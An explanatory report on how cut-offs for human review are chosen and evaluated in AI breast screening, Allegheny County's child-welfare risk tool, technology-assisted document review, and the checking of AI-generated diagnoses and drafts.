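Detection was higher with AI in every row, although only the difference in the middle row was statistically significant. This suggests that the delay was not the only cause. However, most women in the AI group are in the last row, where the earlier rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08% to 1.25%. Oddly, the women in the AI group who had waited longest had the fewest cancers. Perhaps the programme called some higher-risk women sooner, in which case the rows compare women with different levels of risk.

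The programme changed whom it invited first. In the months before AI, women with a previous breast cancer had priority. This probably explains little of the difference between the two periods, because the share of women with earlier breast cancer surgery was almost the same in both (4.6% and 4.7%). But the recall rate in the months before AI was unusually high. In the previous screening round, from 2018 to 2020, it was 2.5%, almost the same as the 2.46% with AI.

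The effect of raising the cut-off is even harder to assess. Recall with AI was 2.72% before the change and 2.29% afterwards. That difference is too large to put down to chance, but the change directly affected only the women who scored 6 or 7. If they made up a fifth of the total, their recall rate would have to have fallen by about two percentage points to explain the difference. That seems a large fall to result from removing one reader, when single readers recalled only 0.40% of all low-risk women. Radiologists may also have been getting used to the software, or the women invited in the second half of 2022 may have been different. Vejborg gives separate before-and-after figures only for recall, so they do not show how the higher cut-off affected the number of cancers found.

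### Interval cancers since the change

The published comparison followed women for at least 180 days, which is too short to count all interval cancers. The researchers expected two years of follow-up by about November 2024, according to AuntMinnie's *AI reduces breast radiologist workload, false-positive cases*. Vejborg's 2026 slides still list interval cancers as the next step.

An undated abstract by Lauritzen and colleagues reports results for 270,974 women, 156,151 of them screened with AI. It does not name the programme, but the lead author and the use of AI for both triage and decision support suggest it is the Danish one. Readings fell by 36%, and interval cancers within two years fell from 30.3% to 26.7% of all cancers counted, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.049).

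The percentage fell because screening found more cancers, 7.8 per 1,000 women with AI compared with 6.5 before. If these rates and the percentages cover the same women, there were about 2.8 interval cancers per 1,000 in both periods. Single reading therefore does not seem to have let more cancers through, but there is no sign that the extra detection prevented any interval cancers.

### How Allegheny County scores a call

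Allegheny County's hotline receives reports that a child may be at risk. State law requires an investigation when the report concerns abuse. For other reports, such as those about neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, call screeners decide whether to "screen in" the family for investigation or "screen out" the report. They make more than 80 decisions a day, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024).

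Call screeners at Allegheny County's child-protection hotline have had a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. The current model uses records from child welfare, the county jail, juvenile probation and other county sources to estimate the probability that a court will order a child's removal from home within two years. Each score from 1 to 20 represents a twentieth of the children in past referrals (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*). A family gets the score of its highest-scoring child.

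This rule makes high scores more common. The top three scores cover 15% of children, but in 2019 the county's high-risk category, which starts at a score of 18, included 24% of referrals, even though it excluded families whose children were all older teenagers.

A removal also differs from a cancer as an outcome because it depends on decisions by caseworkers and a judge, whereas a biopsy can confirm a tumour whoever ordered it. Some children suffer harm that nobody discovers, and some removals may be mistaken, so any count of missed cases at the hotline relies on a proxy.

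### Default decisions and overrides

The county uses the score to set default decisions, which it calls protocols. The limits have changed over time:

| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk protocol: investigate by default | Score 18–20 and a child aged 16 or younger | Score 18–20 and a child under 16 |
| Low-risk protocol: screen out by default | Score 1–10 and every child at least 12 | Score 1–12 and every child at least 7 |
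| All other calls | Screener sees the score and decides | Screener sees the score and decides |

Under the high-risk and low-risk protocols, the screener sees a label instead of the number. Supervisors can override either default, but the 2019 rules required a written justification for not investigating a high-risk family. Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff followed 61% of the automatic recommendations to investigate, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

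The county explains only briefly how it chose the limits. According to its 2024 paper, leadership drove the changes in policy, which also drew on staff input and data analyses. Vaithianathan and colleagues list the 2019 limits in their section on policy without deriving them from costs, a workload target or a sensitivity target. Workload mattered to the county, since Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, name a reasonable workload among the goals they evaluated. The developers compared candidate models partly on their accuracy in the high-risk group, so the cut-off for that group also influenced the choice of model.

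### What the default did

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, compared cases from before the tool (January 2015 to July 2016) with cases from October 2019 onwards. They also applied the newer model to the old cases, so that both periods could be sorted into the same risk categories. A case is one child in one referral, or in several referrals made close together. The last two columns show how often a child left home within 180 days although nobody had investigated the original report.

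| Risk category | Investigated, before | Investigated, with tool | Later removal, before | Later removal, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk protocol | 31.3% | 19.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Low | 36.3% | 26.9% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Medium | 46.5% | 40.0% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| High | 51.9% | 52.9% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| High-risk protocol | 50.8% | 81.9% | 7.1% | 2.8% |

Before the tool was introduced, screeners investigated calls in its top two risk categories about equally often. Afterwards, the rate hardly changed in the "high" category, where screeners saw a number, but rose by 31 percentage points in the other, where the default was to investigate. A gradual rise in risk would not produce such a jump, so the default probably accounts for much of it.

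Removals without an earlier investigation, which count as missed cases, fell from about 13 to 5 per 1,000 cases. This rate can fall simply because more high-risk families are investigated, since a later removal then no longer counts as a miss, even if the investigation achieved nothing for the child. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also caution that they could not fully separate the tool's effect from that of other policy changes, and that the pandemic began during the second period.

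The default added about 1,600 high-risk investigations, while screeners investigated about 700 fewer cases in the three lowest categories. Roughly half of the high-risk investigations led to no services for the family. *The Allegheny Family Screening Tool's Overestimation of Utility and Risk* (Samant, Shemtov and colleagues, 2023) reports that families describe investigations as frightening, invasive and stigmatising. A second reading of a mammogram places no comparable burden on the woman, but for child-protection investigations the cost of a review, c, in the decision formula should include the burden on the family as well as the caseworker's time.

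### The 2023 audit

The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, published an audit of the tool in 2023, *The Devil is in the Details*. The auditors argue that technical choices in the tool work as policy decisions, and they tested several of these choices on county data from 2010 to 2014.

The county's rules classify a family by its highest score. The auditors imagine a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18 respectively. The report concerns only the five-year-old. The screener could see all three scores or only the five-year-old's, but the whole family is labelled "high risk" because of the eldest. When the auditors looked at children individually, they found similar shares of Black and non-Black children at most score levels. Under the household rule, 33% of Black households were labelled high risk, compared with 20% of non-Black households.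 Differences in household size did not explain the gap.

The auditors also retrained the model without juvenile probation records. This lowered the AUC only from 0.739 to 0.737, but reduced the share of affected families labelled high risk by more than 10%. As with breast density in the Swedish mammography study, a change that barely affects the AUC can move many cases across a cut-off.

The auditors quote the developers as calling the threshold for selecting the model's variables "rather arbitrary". That description does not apply to the limits of 12 and 18. But the auditors also quote a 2018 research paper in which the developers and their co-authors called the division into twentieths "not a principled decision".

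*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) criticises the county's consultation. The county held six community meetings about the project, but the outside stakeholders named in its process evaluation were mainly professionals, such as service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. People who might be investigated after a hotline call could weigh a needless investigation against a missed case quite differently from these professionals.

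### The county's reply

The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none by publication. The tool's designers did not respond either, according to ACLU of Florida. The county did defend one disputed choice, the use of disability data, to Ho and Burke of the Associated Press, saying that the data are "predictive of the outcomes" and that parents with disabilities may need additional support. That does not fully answer the audit, because a predictive variable can add little to what the other variables already show, and the audit's model without the behavioural health records had almost the same AUC.

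The county's 2024 paper argues that the tool narrowed the racial gap. It cites a study in which the difference between Black and white children's investigation rates, among the highest-risk referrals, fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. The tool's two lead developers co-wrote that study, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Research/Working Papers*, but the independent evaluation also found a reduction. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince adjusted for risk category, age and other factors and found that the gap fell from 5.0 to 3.4 points.

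Their unadjusted figures moved in the opposite direction. Screeners investigated 49% of Black children's cases and 42% of white children's before the tool, and 57% and 43% with it, so the overall gap doubled. Changes in who was reported may explain part of the increase, and the default probably explains part too. If the share of households rated high risk is 13 percentage points higher among Black households than white ones, and the default raises investigations in that category by 31 points, the gap grows by about four points.

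So the county and its critics can both be right about the numbers. Screeners now treat children with the same score more alike, but more Black children have scores that trigger an investigation. Whether that is fair depends on whether the score reflects real danger as well for Black children as for others. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince point out that nobody knows the true rates of maltreatment.

### Separating the cut-off from everything else

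Routine use shows how staff respond when the decisions are real and no study team is present. Allegheny's supervisors rejected two in five recommendations to investigate, and Copenhagen raised its limit after less than six months. Archived data could not have shown either in advance. But managers rarely change a cut-off without changing other things too. Copenhagen introduced single reading and highlighting together, while the wait between screens was growing. Allegheny changed its model, its display and its age limits along with its cut-offs.

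A programme can learn more from its own figures if it changes the limit at some clinics before others. If the Capital Region had raised the limit to 7 at two of its five screening clinics in May 2022 and at the other three six months later, it could have compared women screened in the same months, by the same radiologists, under different limits. The only drawback would have been a delay in part of the workload saving.

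In the Allegheny tool's first year, a fault caused it to display some wrong scores. The county's 2024 paper cites research showing that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones, so the screeners were evidently using other information about the family. However, they may find it easier to disregard a wrong score than a default that only a supervisor can override.

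Another method is to compare cases just above and just below a cut-off. Families who score 17 and 18 should face almost the same risk, but only those at 18 can fall under the default to investigate. If fewer children in the families at 18 later needed hospital treatment for injuries, the default would be the likely reason. Vaithianathan and colleagues have already linked referrals to hospital records, which depend less on the agency's own decisions than removals do. The result would apply only near 18, so it could support moving the cut-off to 17 or 19 but not to 10. In Copenhagen, the same comparison around a score of 7 would include very few cancers, because radiologists found only 14 in more than 50,000 low-risk examinations and not all of those were close to the cut-off.

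## Document review: tests where the sensitivity target comes first

Researchers who study document review have test collections in which people have labelled every document, so they can count the cases a cut-off misses, whereas Copenhagen and Allegheny County can only estimate how many theirs miss.

Most of these tests concern systematic reviews and lawsuits. A systematic review summarises all the studies on a question, such as whether a drug works, and may require screening thousands of titles and abstracts to find a few dozen relevant papers. In a lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other, and lawyers search emails and files for the "responsive" ones, meaning those the demand covers. In both tasks, software ranks the documents and people read from the top. Many systems use each decision to re-rank the unread documents. Reviewers therefore choose when to stop, and stopping earlier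 has the same effect as raising a cut-off. They usually start from a sensitivity target, which they call a recall target.

### Work saved over sampling

Cohen and colleagues introduced the standard measure of saved work in *Reducing workload in systematic review preparation using automated citation classification* (2006). It compares the software's ranking with random order, in which people would have to read about 95% of a collection to find 95% of the relevant documents. Work saved over sampling at 95% sensitivity, or WSS@95%, is

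WSS@95% = (documents left unread / all documents) − 0.05.

One of Cohen's collections has 2,544 papers on ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drugs, and 41 of them are relevant. *Automation of Citation Screening for Systematic Literature Reviews using Neural Networks* (Kusa, Hanbury and Knoth, 2022) reports that the 2006 software scored 0.566 on this collection. Adding back the 0.05 gives 61.6% unread, or about 1,567 papers. Reviewers would read the other 977 and find 39 of the 41 relevant papers. In random order they would have to read about 2,417 to find as many, so the ranking saves 1,440 readings, or 56.6% of the collection. The software reduced the reading for 11 of Cohen's 15 drug topics, and by half or more for three of them.

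Scores from different collections are hard to compare because people must read the relevant documents even when the ranking is perfect, which limits the highest possible score. Kusa and colleagues put that limit at 94% for a topic where 0.5% of papers are relevant and 69% for one where 27% are. Scores can also vary by chance. In *Evaluation design conditions the expert-vs-auto MeSH gap* (2026), seven runs of the same command on papers about statins gave scores up to 0.144 apart on the same part of the data.

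### Why hindsight flatters a method

WSS@95% assumes that people stop as soon as they have found 95% of the relevant documents. Researchers can tell when that happens in a labelled collection, but a team working on a new review can't. *Open Source Software for Efficient and Transparent Reviews* (2020) reports an average WSS@95% of 83% for ASReview, a free screening program. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) reports an average saving of 17% with a stopping rule that a live team could use. Its tests used different collections and a deliberately basic model, so knowing when 95% has been reached explains only part of the gap.

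One of their collections shows how large that part can be. It has 5,999 papers, of which 47 are relevant, and the ranking put 45 of the relevant ones among the first 970. In hindsight, reviewers could have stopped there and saved 84% of the work. During a real review, the team would not know whether the other 5,029 papers included two relevant ones or twenty. To be 95% confident of having met the target, they would have to read at least 3,180 more papers, which would reduce the saving to 31% or less.

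Some researchers use even more hindsight. *Bag of concepts can enhance other text representations for medical systematic review* (2026) reports the saving at the training round that turned out best, which a live team could not have picked, and describes the result as retrospective.

### Stopping rules and what they guarantee

The figure of 3,180 comes from Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test, which works as follows:

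1. People read in ranked order until the software seems to have found most of the relevant documents.
2. They read the remaining documents in random order.
3. They work out K, the smallest number of relevant documents that the remaining pile could have held at the start of step 2 if they are still short of the target.
4. They calculate the chance of finding as few relevant documents as they did if the pile had held K, and stop when this chance falls below 5%.

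If a pile of N documents held K relevant ones, the chance of reading n documents without finding any of the K would be about (1 − n/N)^K. In the example, N is 5,029 and K is 3, so people have to read about 3,180 documents, and more if they find a relevant one. In a collection on proton beam therapy with 240 relevant papers, K was 13 at the same stage, and the minimum was about 700 of 3,369. The rule therefore saves more work when there are many relevant documents to find.

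The sensitivity guarantee holds even if the software ranks documents poorly, but the review then takes longer. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen compared the test with simpler rules on 21 past reviews, running each rule 100 times per review.

| Stopping rule | Runs that missed the 95% target | Work saved |
|---|---|---|
| The test, with random reading | 3.3% | 15% on average |
| The test, with ranked reading | 0.95% | 17% on average |
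| Stop after 50 irrelevant documents in a row | 39% | 41% on average |
| Estimate the total from a first sample | 39.7% | Most often none |

The second version treats documents read in ranked order as if they were a random sample. This is cautious as long as the ranking is no worse than chance.

Estimating the total number of relevant documents fails because small errors have large effects. If the estimate is too low, people stop early, and if it is too high, they never reach the target number and read everything. In a collection of 20,000 documents with 500 relevant, a first sample of 1,000 leads to a useful result only 23% of the time. *When to stop reviewing* gives the example of a sample of 100 from 10,000 studies, where five relevant ones suggest a total of 500, but the true total could be anywhere from about 160 to 1,130 because of chance variation.

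Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test can pass by luck because people repeat it after every document. The same problem arises when an institution tries many cut-offs on the same data. The failure rates stayed below 5%, but Callaghan and Müller-Hansen did not derive a correction for repeated testing.

Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, avoid the problem by fixing the stopping point in advance. Before the main review, a separate team labels a random sample and sets aside the relevant documents it contains. The main reviewers don't know which these are, and they stop once they have come across a certain number of them. For a target of 80% sensitivity with 95% confidence, the numbers are:

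| Relevant documents in the sample | Number to find before stopping | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 30 | 28 | 93% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

All five rows give the same guarantee, but a small sample usually makes people read more than they need to. If one of the 14 documents is unusual, the software may rank it near the bottom. In one test on about 161,000 news stories, the worst run with 14 documents took 152,000 reviews. For another topic, the worst run with 14 took 14 times as much reviewing as the worst run with 30. However, a larger sample does not always reduce the total work. Only 0.24% of the stories were about Algeria, so each relevant one in the sample meant labelling about 410 others. The ranking placed all the Algerian stories within the first 6,400 documents, and the smallest sample required the least reviewing overall.

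### How an elusion test can mislead

Lawyers often check a finished review with an elusion test. They read a random sample of the discarded documents and calculate the share that is relevant, called the elusion rate. As with the suppressed hospital alarms, this rate can be low even when sensitivity is poor.

Suppose a team keeps 10,000 of 100,000 documents and discards the other 90,000, of which 0.5% are relevant. The team has missed 450 relevant documents, and its sensitivity depends on how many relevant documents the full collection contained.

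| Relevant documents in the collection | Missed | Elusion rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 450 | 0.5% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 450 | 0.5% | 77.5% |
| 600 | 450 | 0.5% | 25% |

When relevant documents are rare, the elusion rate is roughly the prevalence multiplied by the share of relevant documents missed, as Dimm shows in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*. If one document in 200 is relevant, a search that found nothing would still have an elusion rate of only 0.5%.

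Sampling error also makes estimates of sensitivity imprecise. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 500,000 documents, 10,000 of them relevant. A sample of 1,500 from the discarded pile contains 10 relevant documents, an elusion rate of 0.67%. This implies a sensitivity of 67%, with a confidence interval from 41% to 83%.

A 2023 patent case between Deal Genius and O2COOL depended partly on such a test. Deal Genius had used search terms rather than AI, but the test works the same way. The company sampled 2,397 documents from a discarded pile of 590,706 and found two relevant ones, or 0.08%. The pile later grew to 662,502. In *Order Addressing the Parties’ Dispute Re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, the court's special master, Favro, estimated that it held about 530 relevant documents. Because the sample contained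 only two, the true number could be anywhere from about 70 to 2,000.

One extra search term then turned up 28 relevant documents, none of which had been in the sample. Favro took this as a reason to doubt the test and ordered Deal Genius to review 50 more documents. But a random sample the size of the first would contain, on average, only 0.1 of the 28, so their absence was to be expected in a test that small.

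Some lawyers pass a review only if the sample contains no relevant documents. Dimm calculates that, at a prevalence of 1%, a clean sample of about 1,200 documents is enough to rule out a sensitivity below 70%, while estimating sensitivity directly takes about 40,000. But even a good review, with a sensitivity of 90%, would pass this test only about three times in ten, and repeating the test until the review passes would defeat its purpose.

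Dimm proposes testing a sample from the whole collection in stages. For a sensitivity of about 75%, the team first checks 25 relevant documents. It accepts the review if the search found at least 24 of them and rejects it if the search found 14 or fewer. Otherwise it enlarges the sample, up to 400 relevant documents. Dimm set the limits at each stage to keep the overall risk of a wrong decision low.

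### Targets in practice

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health care, uses a classifier to discard records that are unlikely to report a randomised trial. *Machine learning reduced workload with minimal risk of missing studies* (Thomas, McDonald and colleagues, 2021) reports that Cochrane's search specialists required a sensitivity of at least 99% and gave this priority over reducing workload. The researchers scored 49,025 labelled records, including 1,587 trials, and set the cut-off at the score that kept 99% of the trials. This discarded 58% of the records. Only about one in 12 of the remaining records reported a trial.

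They then tested the cut-off on 44,007 studies from published Cochrane reviews. The classifier missed 224 (0.5%), most of them old. A study counted as missed only if every report of it scored below the cut-off. These figures exclude records with very short titles or abstracts. When those were included, the classifier missed 6.2% of 58,283 studies, so Cochrane has people check the short records instead. As with the high-risk cervical slides, the result depends on both the cut-off and which cases the software handles. In 2018, people did not have to check 185,039 of 449,480 records because of the classifier.

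Scores from Cochrane's classifier for COVID-19 studies show how much screening work a lower sensitivity target would have saved. *Machine learning reduced workload for the Cochrane COVID-19 Study Register* gives scores for 16,123 records, 6,005 of them relevant. The researchers chose a cut-off of 7 to keep more than 99% of the relevant records. The other rows are calculated from the published score bands.

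| Cut-off | Records left unread | Relevant records lost | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 29% | 55 | 99.1% |
| 10 | 35% | 91 | 98.5% |
| 20 | 47% | 220 | 96.3% |
| 30 | 53% | 400 | 93.3% |

Many review teams use 95% sensitivity as a benchmark because human screeners do about as well. The comparison is reasonable but rough, since a single human screener missed between 0% and 11% of the papers included in the final report for five systematic reviews in *The semi-automation of title and abstract screening*. Published reviews often omit their stopping rule. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* found 96 reviews in which software had excluded records without a human check, and 57 of them did not state when the team had stopped reading.

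American courts set no fixed sensitivity target. Federal rules limit discovery, the exchange of documents before trial, to what is proportional to the needs of the case. Judges consider the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the documents would help, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit. In the decision formula, this means comparing the cost of a review, c, with the loss from a missed document, L. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the document-review company Relativity, therefore reject the common view that a review is complete at 75% or 80%. A major patent case may justify a higher target than a routine employment dispute.

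The side handing over documents may also not want to exceed the target. Lewis and colleagues point out that a party required to produce 80% of the responsive documents is no happier if its opponent receives 90%. Lawyers also cannot rely on their own impression of how well a search went. In a 1985 study that Ahmadia and colleagues describe, experienced lawyers believed their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the responsive documents, but the searches had found only about 20%.

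### Language models as screeners

A language model can screen documents using a written description of what is relevant, without thousands of labelled examples. Every row below except the fourth comes from several tests collected in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026). The fourth row comes from *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026), in which Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues trained a small model on human decisions from one review.

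| Test | Relevant papers missed | Irrelevant papers removed |
|---|---|---|
| FlanT5 | 5.5% | 32% |
| Another language model | 2.9% | 38% |
| GPT-4, six clinical reviews | 24% | 91% |
| Yamoah and colleagues, small trained model | 8.8% | 86% |
| Stepwise method (2026), two validation studies | 0% | 86% to 93% |

FlanT5 would leave people about two-thirds of the irrelevant papers to read. GPT-4 would miss about a quarter of the relevant ones, but it dates from 2023, so its result is a poor guide to current models. The 2026 stepwise method did much better, but by the earlier calculation, finding all of 30 relevant papers would still be consistent with a true sensitivity of about 90%.

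Yamoah and colleagues screened 8,277 studies, but their percentages are consistent with only 34 relevant ones, of which the model missed three. With so few relevant studies, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 76% to 98%. The test also appears to include studies used in training, which would make the model look better than it is.

Each row describes one operating point. A model that answers only yes or no has no score threshold to adjust, so the wording of its instructions determines how many documents it keeps. Ahmadia and colleagues advise lawyers to test the instructions on about 1,000 random documents before running the model on the whole collection, and to test again if the instructions, the model or the documents change. People can review the documents the model is uncertain about. A sample of 1,000 is small when relevant documents are rare. At a prevalence of 2%, it contains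 about 20 relevant documents, and finding 18 of them would be consistent with a sensitivity anywhere from 68% to 99%.

Human labels may also understate how well these models do. *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews of prognosis studies* notes that tired screeners make mistakes, so some of a model's apparent false alarms may be documents that people wrongly rejected. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a study in which generative AI found 96% of responsive documents and human reviewers found about 55%.

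### What carries over to other triage

These checks are practical because a lawyer can read a sampled email and decide within minutes whether it is responsive. A team can therefore test the discarded documents before it stops reviewing. A breast screening programme, by contrast, may have to wait years for interval cancers to appear before it can count the cases it missed.

Elusion tests are also weak in screening because positives are rare. In the ten-band example, a cut-off after band 9 leaves a fifth of the positives unread. Even if the programme could identify every positive in a random sample of 1,500 unread cases, it would find none about one time in seven. Lewis and colleagues' method, which starts from a random sample with known answers, suits fields that can establish early which cases are positive, such as tuberculosis screening, where laboratory tests can do this.

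A missed trial can also matter less than a missed cancer. A review team can return to the discarded records later, and a missed trial may not change the conclusion if dozens of others point the same way. *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation* (2023) proposes judging screening software by how much the missed studies would alter the review's result, which gives a large, decisive trial more weight than a minor one. In the Cochrane test, the 224 missed studies affected 178 of 4,296 reviews, but Thomas and colleagues did not measure whether any conclusions changed. In cancer screening, finding one woman's tumour does not help another woman whose tumour is missed. A sensitivity of 95% may therefore be enough for a systematic review but too low for a screening programme, even with the same ranking and the same share of cases left unread.

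## Cut-offs for checking an AI's own output

When people review an AI system's own output, such as a draft, a diagnosis or a proposed action, each output is a case. A true case is an output that contains an error, and p is the probability that it does. People check outputs with a high score for risk of error or, if the system scores confidence instead, a low confidence score.

People who miss an error often have to deal with it later, when programmers get a bug report about faulty code or a customer complains about a wrong answer. The cut-off therefore affects the length of the queue as well as the number of missed errors.

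### How a long queue raises the cut-off

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, describe this with a mathematical model. A reviewer glances at each draft, estimates p and decides how long to spend checking it. An hour of checking costs θ, because other drafts have to wait. An error that escapes causes a loss L. Checking removes risk quickly at first and then more slowly, so after r hours the remaining risk is pe^(−κr), where κ measures how effective the reviewer is. The reviewer chooses r to minimise

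θr + Lpe^(−κr).

At the start, checking reduces the expected loss at a rate of κLp per hour, so it is worth starting only if

p > θ / (κL).

The cut-off is the earlier rule, c/(dL), with the cost of review and the chance of finding an error both measured per hour. Drafts below the cut-off pass without review. For the rest, the best checking time is ln(κLp/θ)/κ, the time it takes for the remaining risk to fall to the cut-off.

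The cost θ works like the shadow price of a capacity limit, but it rises well before the team reaches that limit. Other things being equal, θ is inversely proportional to the square of the team's spare capacity, so if spare capacity falls from 40% to 20%, both θ and the cut-off quadruple.

In a numerical example, Bartolucci and Vivo set κ and L to 2, so an hour of checking removes about 86% of the risk. They compare two workflows that receive the same number of drafts, but more of the drafts in the second are risky. The checking times below follow from their formula.

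| | Fewer risky drafts | More risky drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time the team is busy | 50% | 62% |
| Cost of an hour's checking (θ) | 0.43 | 1.32 |
| Cut-off | 10.6% | 32.9% |
| Check of a draft with a 30% risk | 31 minutes | None |
| Check of a draft with a 50% risk | 46 minutes | 13 minutes |

Reviewers in the second workflow check less carefully although the drafts are worse. This effect is probably smaller than the model predicts, because the model keeps L fixed. In the example, the team takes an average of 1.5 hours to correct each escaped error, and those hours are also worth more when the queue is long. Adding them to L, at the same values of θ, gives cut-offs of about 8% and 17%, so the cut-off roughly doubles instead of tripling.

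Rework can also make a queue longer even when AI saves time on the average task. In another of their examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, every draft takes half an hour to check and 15% need long repairs, so the average task takes 0.85 hours. If a task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI, because other tasks wait behind the long repairs. AI shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour.

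### When output outgrows review time

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states a simpler condition for meaningful review:

V × L ≤ C.

Here V is the number of outputs, L is the time needed to review one properly (elsewhere, L is the loss), and C is the reviewer time available. If the condition fails, reviewers have to leave some outputs unread or check each one less thoroughly.

Reviewers may find the same number of errors each day even as they miss more. Suppose an AI produces 400 drafts a day, and reviewers have 40 hours a day and need six minutes per draft, so they can check them all. If 5% of drafts contain an error and reviewers catch nine in ten, they find 18 errors and miss two. If the AI then produces 800 drafts a day and reviewers check 400 of them at random, they still find 18 errors but miss 22.

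A cut-off can bring the review load back within reviewers' capacity by letting some outputs pass unread, but only for a time if output keeps growing. Naito calculates that if the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity postpones the overload by 2.6 years. A cut-off that halved the load would postpone it by the same amount, after which the cut-off would have to rise again.

Neither paper tests its model on a real queue, and Naito describes the condition as an uncalibrated hypothesis. Naito cites some evidence for one part of the argument, from a study of patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid.

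### Which diagnoses a clinician need not check

Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a cut-off on AI diagnoses in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*. A small language model that can run on a hospital's own computers questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests from a real patient's past record and submitted a diagnosis.

To rank the cases, the researchers gave the same language model the evidence it had collected, but not the diagnosis or the reasoning behind it, and asked whether the evidence was enough to support a diagnosis. The model chose from five levels, from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient". The researchers then calculated a score from 0 to 1 by averaging the levels, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, rather than using its single answer. Cases above the cut-off would go ahead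 without a clinician's review.

The main test covered 551 emergency cases, and the AI got 88 of them wrong. The third row is calculated from the study's computing costs.

| Share accepted without review | Right among accepted cases | Errors accepted, of 88 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 3 |
| 59.5% | 98% | 6 |
| About 78% | 95% | About 21 |
| 100% | 84.0% | 88 |

Moving the cut-off from the first row to the second saves about 17 reviews for each extra error accepted, while moving it from the second to the third saves only about seven.

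Clinicians would get the harder half of the cases, where about 31% of the AI's diagnoses were wrong. Qiu and colleagues recommend hiding the AI's diagnoses for these cases by default, so that busy clinicians do not simply accept them.

The results were much less consistent on other cases:

| Cases | Right, all cases | Right, highest-scoring half |
|---|---|---|
| Acute abdominal pain | 81.5% | 96.7% |
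| Nine groups of specialties | 48.2% | 55.5% |
| Liver cancer, full records | 92.3% | 98.9% |
| Liver cancer, no scan reports | 79.0% | 84.6% |

A larger model raised the figure for the mixed specialties to 86.1%, still below the 95% that Qiu and colleagues required. A hospital that used the cut-off from the emergency cases in other specialties could therefore accept many wrong diagnoses.

They propose that each hospital first test the cut-off on its own past cases. If the hospital can't show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of accepted diagnoses are right, it would run the AI five times on every consultation and rank cases by how well the answers agree. If that also fails, clinicians would review every case. In simulations with 300 test cases, the emergency set nearly always passed at the first step, while the abdominal set usually needed five runs. The statistical test is slightly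 lenient, because it passes 52 accepted cases without an error, whereas the exact calculation used earlier for sensitivity targets would require 59.

### How far to trust an AI's own confidence

The simplest score is the AI's own stated confidence. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with 16 AI agents, which stated their confidence as a percentage on 750 clinical audits, such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured after a scan. The chance that a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one (the AUC) was only 0.56 to 0.71. Even in the half of cases where the agents were most confident, they were right only 75% to 84% of the time.

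Many of the stated percentages were also identical. One agent used only five different values, so there were few places to put a cut-off. People would have had to review all of that agent's cases to reach the study's target of 76% reliability.

The quality of the confidence score can matter more than small differences in accuracy. Two agents gave the right answer in 72.8% and 72.5% of cases, but to meet the same target, people would have to review 39.2% of the first agent's cases and 29.6% of the second's. The review figures assume human reviewers are right 90% of the time, which the study did not measure.

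Some other forms of confidence score work better. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, built an agent that chooses from fixed options and gives a probability for each. They tested it on 546 past emergency admissions, accepting a diagnosis if the agent's confidence in it was at least 0.70. The agent's diagnosis met this cut-off in 49.3% of cases, and 98.5% of those diagnoses were right. The confidence score's AUC was 0.83, about the same as for agreement between five runs of a language-model agent.

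An AI's confidence in its own answer can be a reasonable basis for a cut-off, but the mistake that makes an answer wrong can also raise the confidence. Bao and colleagues found four wrong diagnoses above their cut-off. In each case, confidence had jumped from below 0.5 to above 0.7 when the agent read a single imaging report.

Hiding the diagnosis, as Qiu and colleagues did, does not fully solve this. In one case, the score was high because the AI had enough evidence to recognise an inflamed gallbladder, but it misread that evidence and diagnosed a less serious gallstone attack. Four further runs gave the right diagnosis, so comparing answers would have helped. But in some of the liver cases, all five runs gave the same wrong answer.

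None of these studies compares an AI's confidence with an independently developed risk score on the same cases. The main advantage of a validated external score is that someone has already measured how many errors fall on each side of a cut-off. When an AI states 90% confidence, a hospital does not know how often it is wrong until it checks the AI's output against known answers.

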